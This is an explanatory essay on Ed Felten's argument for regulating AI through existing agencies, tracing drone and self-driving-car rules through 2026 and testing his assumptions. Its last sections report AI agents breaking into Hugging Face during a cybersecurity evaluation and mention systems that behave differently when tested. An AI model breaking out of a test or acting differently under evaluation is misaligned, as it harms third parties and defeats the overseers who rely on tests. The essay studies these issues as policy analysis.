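# Ed Felten's case for regulating AI through existing agencies

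## What Felten has said about who should regulate AI

Edward W. Felten (born 1963) is an American computer scientist who has worked at Princeton University and in the US federal government. In 2016 he helped lead the Obama administration's work on artificial intelligence. In December 2017 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed no special regulations, because regulators could adjust their existing rules in the fields they already oversaw. Others have since proposed a dedicated public body for AI, or licences for the companies that build it. Felten made an early case for relying on existing regulators instead, though he put it more cautiously than a one-line summary suggests.

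Felten joined Princeton's computer science department in 1993 and became known for his work in computer security. He testified for the government in its antitrust case against Microsoft, and in 2006 he and two graduate students showed that malicious software could steal votes on a widely used voting machine with little risk of detection. From 2011 to 2012 he was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. From 2015 to 2017 he was deputy US chief technology officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then returned to Princeton, where he directed the Center for Information Technology Policy until 2019. From 2018 to January 2025 he sat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. He retired from Princeton in 2021 and is chief scientist of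 Offchain Labs, a blockchain company he co-founded.

### Four terms

Sectoral regulation means that the agency already responsible for a field also oversees AI in that field. If a bank starts using software to make loan decisions, the regulator that used to check the loan officers' decisions now checks the software's.

Under a risk-based approach, regulators decide what rules a product needs by weighing the risks AI adds against the risks it removes. For example, they would weigh the chance that a car's automatic brake prevents a crash when the driver looks away against the chance that it stops the car suddenly for a plastic bag.

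An AI agency would be a single public body whose main task is to oversee AI in every field. The same agency would be responsible for a talking toy, a program that screens job applicants and a delivery drone. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before building or releasing certain AI systems, much as people need a licence to drive.

These arrangements can coexist. A sectoral regulator can take a risk-based approach, and an AI agency could exist without the power to license. So someone who opposes special rules for AI does not necessarily oppose a new agency, and this distinction matters in Felten's case.

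### The 2016 consultation and report

In May 2016 the administration chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Felten co-chaired it with an official from the Department of Commerce. Between 24 May and 7 July his White House office ran five public workshops with universities and other partners. The first, in Seattle, covered law and governance, and the fourth, in Pittsburgh, covered safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person.

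The Office of Science and Technology Policy also asked for written comments. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) went out on 27 June and closed on 22 July. Replies were voluntary, were limited to 2,000 words, and did not have to cover every question. The legal and governance implications of AI came first on the list of topics. In September Felten and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in the same office, announced the release of the comments on the White House website (Felten and Lyons, 2016). They counted 161 responses, from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry.

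The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) followed on 12 October. In its chapter on regulation, the government advises policymakers to start by asking whether existing rules already deal with a risk. It then reports a "general consensus" among public commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". According to the report, the commenters thought the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient and wanted agencies to adapt the rules where necessary.

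The word "inadvisable" therefore describes the commenters' view. This is easy to miss because the paragraph's last sentence returns to the government's own view, advising agencies to protect the public while leaving room for innovation. The two positions are close, but the government's advice is about where a policy discussion should begin, and a discussion that begins with existing rules may still end with new ones. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Smart Regulations The Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short note from the week after publication, correctly presented the commenters' view as theirs.

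It is harder to say whether "consensus" fairly describes the comments. The report gives no tally. Its footnote cites a post by Felten and Lyons on Medium, and in their companion announcement on the White House site they thank the respondents without summarising their views. The remaining evidence is the comments themselves, which the White House published in full as the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

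One of the first 35 entries reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!" One person appears three times and another submitted the same text twice, so 161 is the number of submissions, not people. Most of the 35 don't discuss regulation. Two say existing rules will broadly work. A college student would apply current safety rules and adapt the law case by case, and David Colleen of the software company SapientX called the existing legal structure for illegal uses of software "fine".

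At least five want something more:

- Stefano Albrecht, of the University of Texas at Austin, asked for clear laws on who answers when an autonomous program does something wrong.
- Andrew Olney, of the University of Memphis, wanted a legal framework quickly, and wondered whether proof of safety might require something like clinical trials.
- A third respondent wanted an independent organisation to vet autonomous software, on the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods.
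- A fourth would have government regulate AI as a kind of household utility.
- A fifth asked for legislation to put AI technology in the public domain.

These entries come mostly from individuals writing on their own behalf, so they cannot overturn a judgement about all 161. Some of the requests are also compatible with the reported consensus, because a law on liability is very different from broad regulation of AI research. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that the structure of existing regulation was enough.

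Organisations also differed. The Mercatus Center's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a response from a research centre at George Mason University, argued for patience and for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try a technology without asking first. This matches the reported consensus. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from a group that campaigns on digital rights, skipped the question on law and governance. It urged the government to act quickly, chiefly on jobs and training, and warned of bias in algorithms. If many respondents also skipped the question, the consensus was only among those who chose to address it, which is weaker than agreement among all 161.

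Felten's own contribution to the report is hard to isolate. He co-chaired the subcommittee that developed it, but that subcommittee included twenty departments and agencies and seven offices of the president's staff. A higher committee reviewed the text and concurred with it. The covering letter carries the names of John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, but not Felten's. The report is good evidence of a position he helped produce, but not of what he would have written alone.

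### The 2017 testimony

Felten testified on 12 December 2017, as a Princeton professor, before the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on communications, technology, innovation and the internet. He was one of five witnesses called to talk about machine learning. His written testimony, *Digital Decision-Making* (2017), opens its section on regulation with the sentence "There is no need to create special regulations for AI." He went on to say that in sectors that are already regulated, existing rules were protecting the public, and regulators needed only to consider whether and how to adjust them. His examples were self-driving cars and drones.

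He put it slightly differently aloud, telling the senators that there was no need for special regulations "just for AI at this time", according to the Senate's printed record of the hearing (2017). The word "just" makes it clearer that he was objecting to rules about AI as such, not to a road-safety rule that also covers software. "At this time" limits the judgement to that date, and is the same phrase the 2016 report used for its commenters.

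The spoken version is probably the better guide to his view. Quoted alone, the written sentence makes him sound more categorical than he was. Even in writing, he was making a claim about the present, that existing rules "are already protecting the public", and he looked ahead only to a period of at least a decade in which he expected policy to concentrate on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small range of tasks.

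Both versions concern rules. Neither specifies who should write new ones if they became necessary, and neither mentions a new agency or licences for developers. Someone who sees no need for special AI rules would presumably see little need for a special AI regulator, but that is only an inference, and another remark in the hearing record complicates it. Felten said that agencies needed more expertise, advice and coordination in deciding how to adapt their rules, and that "new structures and new policies" to strengthen this expertise would be very beneficial. The phrase could cover an advisory office or a hiring scheme. It shows that he was open to new arrangements inside government, at least for advice, but it does not amount to endorsing a new regulator.

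In his written testimony, Felten was more conservative on the same point and gave the work to existing bodies. He said the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Commerce could set technical standards and bring together companies and other interested parties, as they had for cybersecurity. The subcommittee he had once co-chaired could be a focal point for coordination between agencies.

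His best-known image from the day is of a car. "We should not step on the brakes," he wrote; the country should reach "for the accelerator and the steering wheel". Braking meant any attempt to stop or substantially slow AI, which he thought counterproductive because the benefits were large and other countries would develop the technology anyway. He did not explain the accelerator, but to speed progress he recommended public research money, better computing education in schools and openness to foreign experts. Steering meant guiding development to protect safety, fairness and accountability. He was less clear about who should steer, since in an earlier passage he wanted to "ask" industry and researchers to do it, while in the closing lines the driver is an unspecified "we". The image conveys his attitude to the pace of AI well but gives almost no indication of which public body should oversee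 it.

### Under questioning

Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the hearing, repeated Felten's line about special regulations to the whole panel and asked whether anyone disagreed. He then described it to another witness, Daniel Castro, as the view that regulation might impede AI. When Wicker asked Felten whether he had mischaracterised his view, Felten said no. He added that "in addition to sectoral regulation", agencies sometimes had to create new regulatory structures to allow more activity, as the Federal Aviation Administration was doing for commercial drones. This is the clearest sign in the hearing record that Felten thought of his position as sectoral, since he used the term himself. It also shows that he thought regulation could permit activity as well as restrict it.

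Brian Schatz, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that programming could solve the problem of biased data. Felten agreed that technology "can't be the entire solution" and called for combining it with oversight by institutions able to use the controls it provides. He did not say which institutions. When Edward Markey asked about children's privacy, Felten cited an existing law, the 1998 act that requires parental consent for certain uses of children's data.

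On autonomous weapons, Felten argued against leaving decisions to separate bodies. When Schatz asked who was deciding policy on them, Felten answered that this was a matter for discussion "at the highest levels", and that if each contractor, each contracting officer and the State Department went its own way, the uncoordinated policy that resulted would serve the public badly. The remark concerns the armed forces and diplomacy, so it is not evidence that he supported a civilian AI agency. But it shows that his preference for working through existing agencies was not a general preference for decentralised decisions.

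After the hearing, four senators sent Felten written questions. Amy Klobuchar asked about political advertising, Tom Udall about biased data, and Gary Peters about the concentration of AI talent in large firms. None of the senators asked about a new regulator or licences, so the fact that Felten's replies don't mention either is weak evidence of his views on them.

Maggie Hassan came closest to the subject when she asked whether there should be formal or informal guidelines on which tasks are too sensitive to hand to algorithms. Felten replied that it was "too early to establish formal guidelines" because not enough was known about how best to deal with the problems. He said informal guidelines were needed and wanted industry and others to develop them together, perhaps through the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, scientific organisations and non-profits. Meanwhile, he said, an organisation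 switching from human to automated decisions should first test the change in a safe setting. It could publish what testing it had done even if trade secrets or privacy prevented it from disclosing the system itself.

That answer gives a reason that is only implicit in the testimony. He objected to formal guidelines because it was unclear what they should contain, which can change. He also puts a good deal of trust in voluntary work by the companies concerned, for decisions that Hassan had described as ones where "we should not risk getting it wrong".

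Hassan also asked Felten why his old White House office mattered. He listed policy questions, from highway safety to drones and autonomous weapons, that he said government would answer better with technical advisers involved. Here too he was asking for expertise that could serve many agencies. He described the office's director as an adviser and a liaison, and did not mention regulatory powers.

Axios' *AI makers get political* (2018) describes a talk Felten gave to AI researchers that December, a year after he addressed senators, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal. He told the researchers to stop assuming that they knew what was best for people and to join the public debate. He used a mathematical model of democracy to explain why political decisions can look nonsensical from outside, and urged researchers to fight for a place in the room with decision-makers.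 He argued that fairness required giving a voice to the people whose lives the technology would change. As Axios reports it, the talk was about who takes part in decisions on AI and did not address which agency should make them, so it doesn't show whether he still held his 2017 view.

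## How existing regulators would handle AI

In a 2016 report that Felten helped produce, the National Science and Technology Council suggested a method for deciding whether an agency's rules need changing, and applied it to drones and self-driving cars. Felten's testimony a year later does not explain how an agency should make that decision. Both fields now have a ten-year record to check the method against.

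### The test for new rules

The advice concerns products that contain AI and already fall under safety rules, such as cars. It takes up a single paragraph and amounts to four steps:

1. Weigh the risks that AI adds to the product against the risks it removes.
2. If an existing body of regulation covers the risk, ask whether the current rules already deal with it adequately.
3. If they don't, adapt them.
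4. If the adapted rules would raise the cost of compliance or slow a useful innovation, look for ways to reduce those costs without harming safety or fair competition.

Regulators who weigh the risks AI adds against the risks it reduces have to compare it with human performance. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year. A regulator who counted only the new mistakes a self-driving car might make could keep it off the road even if it prevented far more deaths than it caused. Felten made the same comparison when he discussed bias, noting that the alternative to an algorithm is usually a human decision, which may also be wrong or unfair.

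The advice on costs is that policymakers "should consider" cheaper rules, but only ones that leave safety and fair competition intact. On a plain reading, this rules out accepting slightly more danger in return for faster innovation.

Much still depends on the regulator's judgement, because the test doesn't set a figure for how safe is safe enough or explain what to do when the benefits and dangers fall on different people. For example, a passenger benefits from a self-driving car that never gets drunk or tired, but a road worker bears the risk if the car fails to recognise a closed lane. The test also doesn't address risks that no existing regulator covers.

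### Drones and cars in 2016

Within the Department of Transportation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already adapting its rules for aircraft, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was doing the same for car safety.

The FAA's rule for small drones, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016 and allowed widespread non-recreational flights for the first time. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg) and stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres). It could fly only in daylight, never over people, and only within direct sight of a licensed operator. Because a person was watching, the FAA did not have to judge whether a drone could avoid other aircraft by itself. The government planned to relax the limits as experience and data showed how to do so safely. The FAA had designated six test sites to help gather that evidence, and the work there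 included NASA research on managing drone traffic beyond the operator's sight.

Part 107 is a good example of an agency opening up an activity in stages, but a weaker example of an agency regulating AI. It covered aircraft under human control and left most of the hard questions about AI to later rules. The FAA had not yet announced a clear path to rules for fully autonomous flight.

For cars, the department had issued its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy in September 2016. It gave manufacturers and developers a 15-point safety assessment as guidance on designing, testing and deploying automated vehicles. Its model policy for the states separated federal from state responsibilities and aimed for a consistent national framework, while leaving states some room to experiment.

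The policy also described the powers NHTSA already had. The agency could interpret old rules flexibly, grant limited exemptions so that companies could test unusual designs, and get unsafe vehicles off the road, including by recall. This followed the government's own test, which advised starting from existing powers. A final part discussed new powers that NHTSA might seek later, in case the existing ones were not enough.

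### Why test miles prove so little

American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. The National Science and Technology Council called matching that record with self-driving cars "a formidable challenge", and proving that a car had matched it would also be very difficult.

Suppose a self-driving car is exactly as deadly as the average human driver, and that deaths occur independently of one another. The chance that it covers *m* million miles without killing anyone is e^(−*m*/100). At 100 million miles this is about 37%, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the car is safer than a person. The chance falls to 5%, a common threshold in statistics, at about 300 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. The developer would change the software many times in those years, and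 each change would make the earlier miles less informative about the current car.

The rare cases matter for training as well as for proof. A skilled driver will sometimes cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident. A system that learns from examples is more likely to handle such a case correctly if its training included a similar one, but one company's cars may encounter very few.

Commercial airlines already had ways to share safety data across the industry, but the car industry had nothing comparable. It reported only fatal accidents consistently, and states and localities collected other information in different ways, if at all. Lesser crashes and near misses are far more common than deaths, so pooling records of them would let regulators and developers learn from fewer miles of driving. In Recommendation 7, the government therefore called on the Department of Transportation to work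 with industry and researchers to share more data, within the limits of consumer privacy. This approach assumes that near misses and deaths have similar causes, which is plausible but needs checking for a machine whose mistakes differ from a person's.

### Expertise and evidence

Shared data is of little use to an agency that can't interpret it. Recommendation 5 was that agencies setting rules for AI products should bring in technical experts at a senior level to work with agency leaders and staff who knew the existing rules. Recommendation 6 was that agencies should use every available scheme for borrowing and exchanging staff. One such scheme lets federal agencies exchange people temporarily with universities, state governments and other eligible organisations. Felten's 2017 request for "new structures" had a similar aim.

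In his written testimony, Felten doubted that publishing a system's code and data would be enough to hold its developer to account. Trade secrets or privacy concerns may prevent publication. Even with full access, outsiders may struggle to understand a large system, and no advance inspection can reveal everything it will do in the real world.

Felten preferred a method from safety engineering, in which the developer states which safety, fairness or compliance properties the system should have, and under what operating conditions. The developer then supports that claim with detailed evidence from design reviews, laboratory tests, automated analysis and monitoring of the system in use. For example, the developer of a self-driving car might claim that it will not enter a marked road closure on a freeway, in daylight or at night. A regulator could check that claim without seeing all the code,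 and monitoring the car on the road would show if the claim stopped being true.

Felten admitted that the method needed much more work before it could become routine. He thought the main difficulty was connecting the engineering to the administrative work of management, oversight and compliance. The method also does not specify who chooses the properties. If developers choose them, they can leave out the awkward ones, so an agency would need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

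At the hearing, Felten described an active role for public bodies. Asked about bias, he said technology could provide the levers, but "we still need institutions that are able to pull those levers". Another witness, Daniel Castro, had a different emphasis, calling for "fewer cops and more sandboxes". Castro was vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes technological innovation. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches.

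Castro agreed with Felten that policy should be made sector by sector, that results mattered more than access to algorithms, and that regulators might lack the necessary skills. The 2016 report also favoured test beds, which resemble sandboxes. Castro went further on enforcement. He wanted regulators to give priority to companies that caused tangible harm over those that "merely make missteps without injury", and he expected the private sector to deal with many problems, including bias, on its own. Felten did not tell the senators how much harm should trigger enforcement. But a regulator that follows Castro will tend to wait for an injury, while one that holds developers to stated properties can act as soon as a system lacks one.

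### Drone rules since 2016

The FAA has relaxed some of the Part 107 limits, as planned. Since 2021 it has allowed routine flights at night and over people under certain conditions. The line-of-sight limit has been much harder to lift, although operators can apply for individual waivers.

In 2012, Congress first told the FAA to integrate drones into national airspace, and the agency has run repeated trials since. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a "phased, incremental approach" that included a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020. A later round of trials ended in 2025 after identifying further challenges. The next phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo (2026) in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*.

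The FAA has been slow to finish Part 108, the general rule for flights beyond line of sight. Ryan (2026) gives the timetable in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A 2024 law gave the agency four months, until September of that year, to propose a rule. It published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026, and on 3 December it was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had held it since 10 July.

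The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, except when landing or taking off at an airport, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. Some pilots would have to buy equipment or give way so that drone operators could fly farther, and the 2016 test does not address how to divide the burdens and benefits between them.

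The delay has postponed the rule's expected benefits. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to allow routine flights for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, but also stresses that the safety design has to be right. Whether ten years is too long therefore depends partly on how dangerous an earlier rule would have been, which nobody can observe.

The delay is also poor evidence that a different kind of agency would do better. Felten complained in 2017 that work on drones was moving slowly between agencies, and he wanted the other agencies urged to cooperate with the FAA. An AI agency would have to deal with the same pilots and crowded airspace, and would probably have to send its rule through the same White House review. The drone record does show that adapting existing rules can be slow even when the agency and its powers already exist.

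### Self-driving cars since 2016

Federal regulators now collect some of the missing data. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. The agency trimmed the requirements in 2025 to reduce the burden on companies, a change consistent with the 2016 test if safety does not suffer. The order covers crashes but not near misses, so it falls short of the shared record described in the 2016 report.

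NHTSA has also begun to rewrite standards that assume a human driver. In 2022 it adapted its occupant protection rules for vehicles without manual controls, and in September 2025 it announced plans to revise other standards, including those on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights. These are the kind of adaptations Felten meant, but they mostly concern the vehicle's equipment and don't set a standard for how well the software must drive.

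The government has at times acted against its own 2016 recommendations on expertise. In early 2025 the administration dismissed NHTSA employees, including staff of the small office responsible for automation safety. The dismissals don't establish what the agency can do today, but they show that regulating AI through existing agencies is vulnerable to ordinary staffing decisions, since a small office may hold much of a regulator's knowledge of AI.

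The clearest recent test of existing regulators came on 11 November 2026, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless cars operated by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction-zone incidents and that its cars had hit nothing.

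The department needed no new law or agency to restrict Waymo, because it already had what Felten would call a lever in the company's permits. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department changed the permit under which Waymo carries passengers. The restriction also covers the company's permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). So sectoral regulation can require permission in advance, at least for a car on a public road. The department also acted on what Castro might have called a misstep, without waiting for an injury.

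The ban is harder to reconcile with Waymo's overall record, which is very good. In its own published analyses, Waymo found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a reliable comparison requires far fewer miles of driving.

However, an overall average is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane. The department restricted the cars where they had repeatedly failed and let them keep running on city streets, where most of the benefit presumably lies. This is a reasonable way to weigh the risks the cars add against those they remove, and it is better than judging the whole service by its average or its worst moments.

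Waymo has also issued several recalls under the federal system, which are meant to get defects repaired. Until a repair exists, safety may depend on keeping the cars out of the conditions in which they fail, and California could use its permit to do that.

California's order applied only within the state. Waymo also had freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and the company suspended it there by its own decision. The episode also does not show that an AI agency would have acted more slowly or less well. California could respond within six days because the failure happened in plain view on a public road and the department that already regulated the cars could change a permit it had issued. Many other uses of AI have no such permit, and their failures are much harder to see.

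## The assumptions behind the case

Felten's claim was about AI in general, not only cars and drones, so it rests on assumptions that have to hold well beyond transport. He never set them out as a single argument, but his testimony and his answers to senators contain four claims that together support his conclusion:

1. AI is "not a single thing" but different solutions for different tasks.
2. Where a sector or activity already has rules, those rules protect the public.
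3. General AI, which could take on any intellectual task as flexibly as a person, has no clear technical path. Policy should therefore concentrate on narrow AI for "at least the next decade".
4. The policies that suit today's risks are also the right preparation for general AI.

Felten made the first three claims in his written testimony and the fourth in reply to Senator Ted Cruz. The links between them are inferred. He did not say that AI needs many regulators because it is many things, nor did he say what should happen where no sector regulator exists. His claim about existing rules covers only regulated activities, but his conclusion that AI needs no special regulations has no such limit. To reach that conclusion, a reader has to assume that general law, such as liability and consumer protection, is enough for unregulated activities.

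### Different solutions for different tasks

In 2017, AI systems varied because of how they were built. Felten told the senators that expert developers had to "invest significant effort in applying AI to each specific task". A program that read X-rays might share some methods with one that steered a drone, but it needed its own data and development work. A medical regulator could therefore deal with the X-ray program's developer and ignore drones.

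A Stanford panel had already stated the conclusion about regulation that Felten left implicit. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the panel's consensus that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided". The panel reasoned that AI has no clear definition, "isn't any one thing", and poses risks that differ greatly.

General-purpose models have undermined Felten's point about engineering. The same model can now help a bank assess a loan, summarise a patient's notes and write code for a drone. A company that once needed a new system now often needs only written instructions and some testing. Much of the engineering effort Felten described has therefore moved to a few developers whose models serve many sectors. A banking regulator can examine how a lender uses such a model, but the lender did not build it and usually can't fix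 it.

The assumption that risk depends on use has held up much better. An invented fact that is harmless in a bedtime story may be fatal in a prescription, and judging which errors a pharmacist would catch takes medical knowledge. The best defense of Felten's case is that sector regulators oversee uses, which are as varied as ever. But this doesn't address a fault that starts in the model and appears in every use.

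Felten did not treat the variety as permanent. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observed that AI practitioners had mostly built separate solutions for separate problems. He thought it was "an open question" whether some future unification would produce one capability that beats people at nearly everything.

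The lack of a definition has also mattered less than the panel expected. A law can cover particular companies or models without defining all of AI, and lawmakers have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers. They were slow to do so, and in 2021 AI100, the Stanford project behind the panel, still found that few countries had moved definitively to regulate AI specifically, apart from rules on data.

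### What existing rules cover

Some people doubted that existing rules were good enough. Senator Brian Schatz told the 2017 hearing that many laws worked well for AI but that others were too old to be a strong foundation. His example was a 1986 computer-crime law that covered data scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, which companies often used to build AI models. The Mercatus Center reviewed the public comments of 2016 and noted that several respondents thought bias against protected groups might require oversight by public-private ethics bodies or some other government remedy.

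In AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, the Stanford panel also expected AI to keep challenging existing protections for privacy and accountability. It cited a study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there took more responsibility for privacy. So knowing that a sector has rules is not enough to judge how well they protect people.

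A harder problem arises when no regulator can act. Schatz gave an example from the courts. Judges may not base a sentence on whether the defendant has relatives in jail, he said, but machine-learning software uses such facts to calculate risk scores. No federal agency approves sentencing software the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft.

General law gives defendants some protection here, since they can appeal and courts remain bound by the constitution whatever software they use. But appeals deal with one case at a time, and a bias may be visible only in the average over thousands of defendants. Schatz suggested that government should not buy or use AI systems that it can't explain. Government could also require the kind of evidence that Felten wanted from developers before it buys a system. Neither measure would need a new regulator, though someone in the court system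 would have to be able to judge the evidence.

A flaw in a model shared across sectors can be hard for any one sector's regulator to detect. Suppose a model handles a million cases a year in each of ten sectors, and the same hidden flaw causes harm in one case in 100,000. Each sector has about ten harmful cases a year, scattered among many firms, and its regulator may attribute them to chance. Someone who could see all ten sectors would find about 100 cases with a common cause.

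Felten would presumably answer with the coordination between agencies that he asked for in 2017. Regulators could pool their reports and press the firms they oversee, which could then press the developer. Carmakers, for example, are already responsible for the brakes they buy from suppliers. Coordination might well detect the flaw, but getting it repaired could be harder, because a small hospital has little bargaining power over a frontier developer and agencies could ask for different changes. If no agency has authority over the developer, the repair depends on the developer's cooperation or on a court.

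Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not working for a bank, a hospital or an airline, so a sector regulator had no regulated firm through which to reach them. The National Science and Technology Council had warned in 2016 that moving AI safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory into the open one was a major challenge. A regulator who waits for a product to reach the market assumes that the developer decides when that move happens, but these agents got out during a test.

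General law could still respond. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is evidence for Felten's side, because the state did not need an AI regulator to sue. The threat of such suits may also make other developers more careful. However, California filed the suit about four months after the break-in and may not win. Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay, or when nobody can trace the harm to its source.

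Felten's claim about existing rules is therefore reasonable for the regulated sectors he named, if their agencies are competent, but it gives much less support to his wider conclusion that AI needs no special rules anywhere.

### The milestones for general AI

At the hearing, Senator Jerry Moran asked whether general AI was closer to science fiction, "like a James Bond movie", than to the present state of the field. Felten agreed that "today" it was. He said the policy agenda should be based on narrow AI because "narrow AI is what we have". He said of general AI that "it's not close", but that government should stay alert to the possibility of it far in the future.

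In his post on superintelligence, Felten called it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours, "quite possibly within our lifetimes".

The evidence on when general AI would arrive was thin. The 2016 report endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. But it also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, and a review of past technology forecasts which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. Dario Gil, an IBM vice president who testified beside Felten, told Cruz that when scientists say "20-plus years" they mean that they don't know. Such uncertainty gives little reason to expect general AI soon or to count on a decade without it.

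Officials asked researchers how government could recognise that general AI might be approaching. The report gave their answers, which described three kinds of progress and were more useful than a predicted date.

One milestone was AI that could handle broader and less structured tasks, for example a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housework. By late 2026, AI has partly met this milestone. Given a loosely worded request, a single model can complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is well behind at physical work, and no household robot is known to match a person at the full range of housework.

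**One method for many applications.** AI has largely met this condition. In 2016 developers used many separate techniques. They now build most leading systems for text, code, speech and images in much the same way, by training a large neural network on a great deal of data and then refining it with feedback. The unification is incomplete because models still rely on separate tools such as search engines and proof checkers.

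In **transfer learning**, a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The report's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. AI has clearly met this milestone, since general-purpose models do all of these, often from a single instruction and without further training.

These were warning signs, and their appearance does not prove that general AI has arrived. The 2016 definition requires a system to be at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Current models still make odd mistakes on things that people find easy, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. It also argues that excellent results on one type of task do not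 show breadth. In 2017, Felten similarly called successful AI an "alien intelligence" that might handle very complex situations and fail on simple ones.

Felten's ten-year forecast runs until December 2027, and he may still be right about general AI on a strict definition. His advice to concentrate on narrow AI has held up less well. It depended on AI being either narrow or general, but general-purpose models are too broad to count as narrow, even if they are not yet fully general, and they already raise policy questions.

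The 2016 position was open to revision. The report recommended that the subcommittee Felten co-chaired monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced (Recommendation 10). It also recommended that government watch progress in other countries (Recommendation 11) and that industry keep government informed, including about milestones companies expected to reach soon (Recommendation 12). Industry's reporting was voluntary, and the report warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive. Still, anyone who followed these recommendations would by now have reconsidered whether policy should focus on narrow AI.

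### Preparing with today's rules

Cruz quoted warnings about general AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, then asked when Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, would go online. Felten replied "Hopefully never" and added that the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most sceptical of such scenarios. That claim has been harder to make since 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

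Felten's main answer did not depend on who was right. He called present concerns "baby versions" of the ones general AI would raise, and said the policies that make sense now are the ones "we would use to warm up for a general AI future if it comes". The 2016 report made the same argument, advising government to adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

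If the best policy is the same whether or not general AI is coming, nobody needs to estimate how likely it is. The argument fails for any precaution that is worth its cost only if the fears about general AI are justified. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if dangerous general AI arrived is worth taking when the probability of that arrival is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, any probability above 0.1% is enough. Felten's claim therefore assumes that few such precautions exist beyond those that today's risks already justify.

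Many present-day measures remain useful as AI systems become more capable. Some become more valuable, including protecting the systems from intruders, employing technical experts in government, reporting accidents and near misses, and asking developers for evidence that a system has the properties they claim.

Other regulatory tools would work poorly for very capable AI systems. A recall works when the first failures are small and someone can withdraw the product. Human supervision is useful only if the supervisor can follow what the system is doing and stop it in time. Laboratory tests are weaker evidence about a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Rules on consent to the use of personal data protect privacy, which is important, but they would do little to keep a very capable system under control.

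The value of strict isolation during testing depends on what the AI system can do. In 2017 it would have been a waste of money for a program that labelled photographs, but it is plainly worth having for agents that can break into another company's computers. In Felten's defence, the 2016 report recommended that AI developers learn risk management from industries such as aviation and power generation, and it also called for research on longer-term capabilities. A regulator who took this advice seriously could well decide to require strict isolation. But Felten's method relies on learning from dangers that have already appeared in a mild form, so it works only if the mild form comes first, and early enough to act on.

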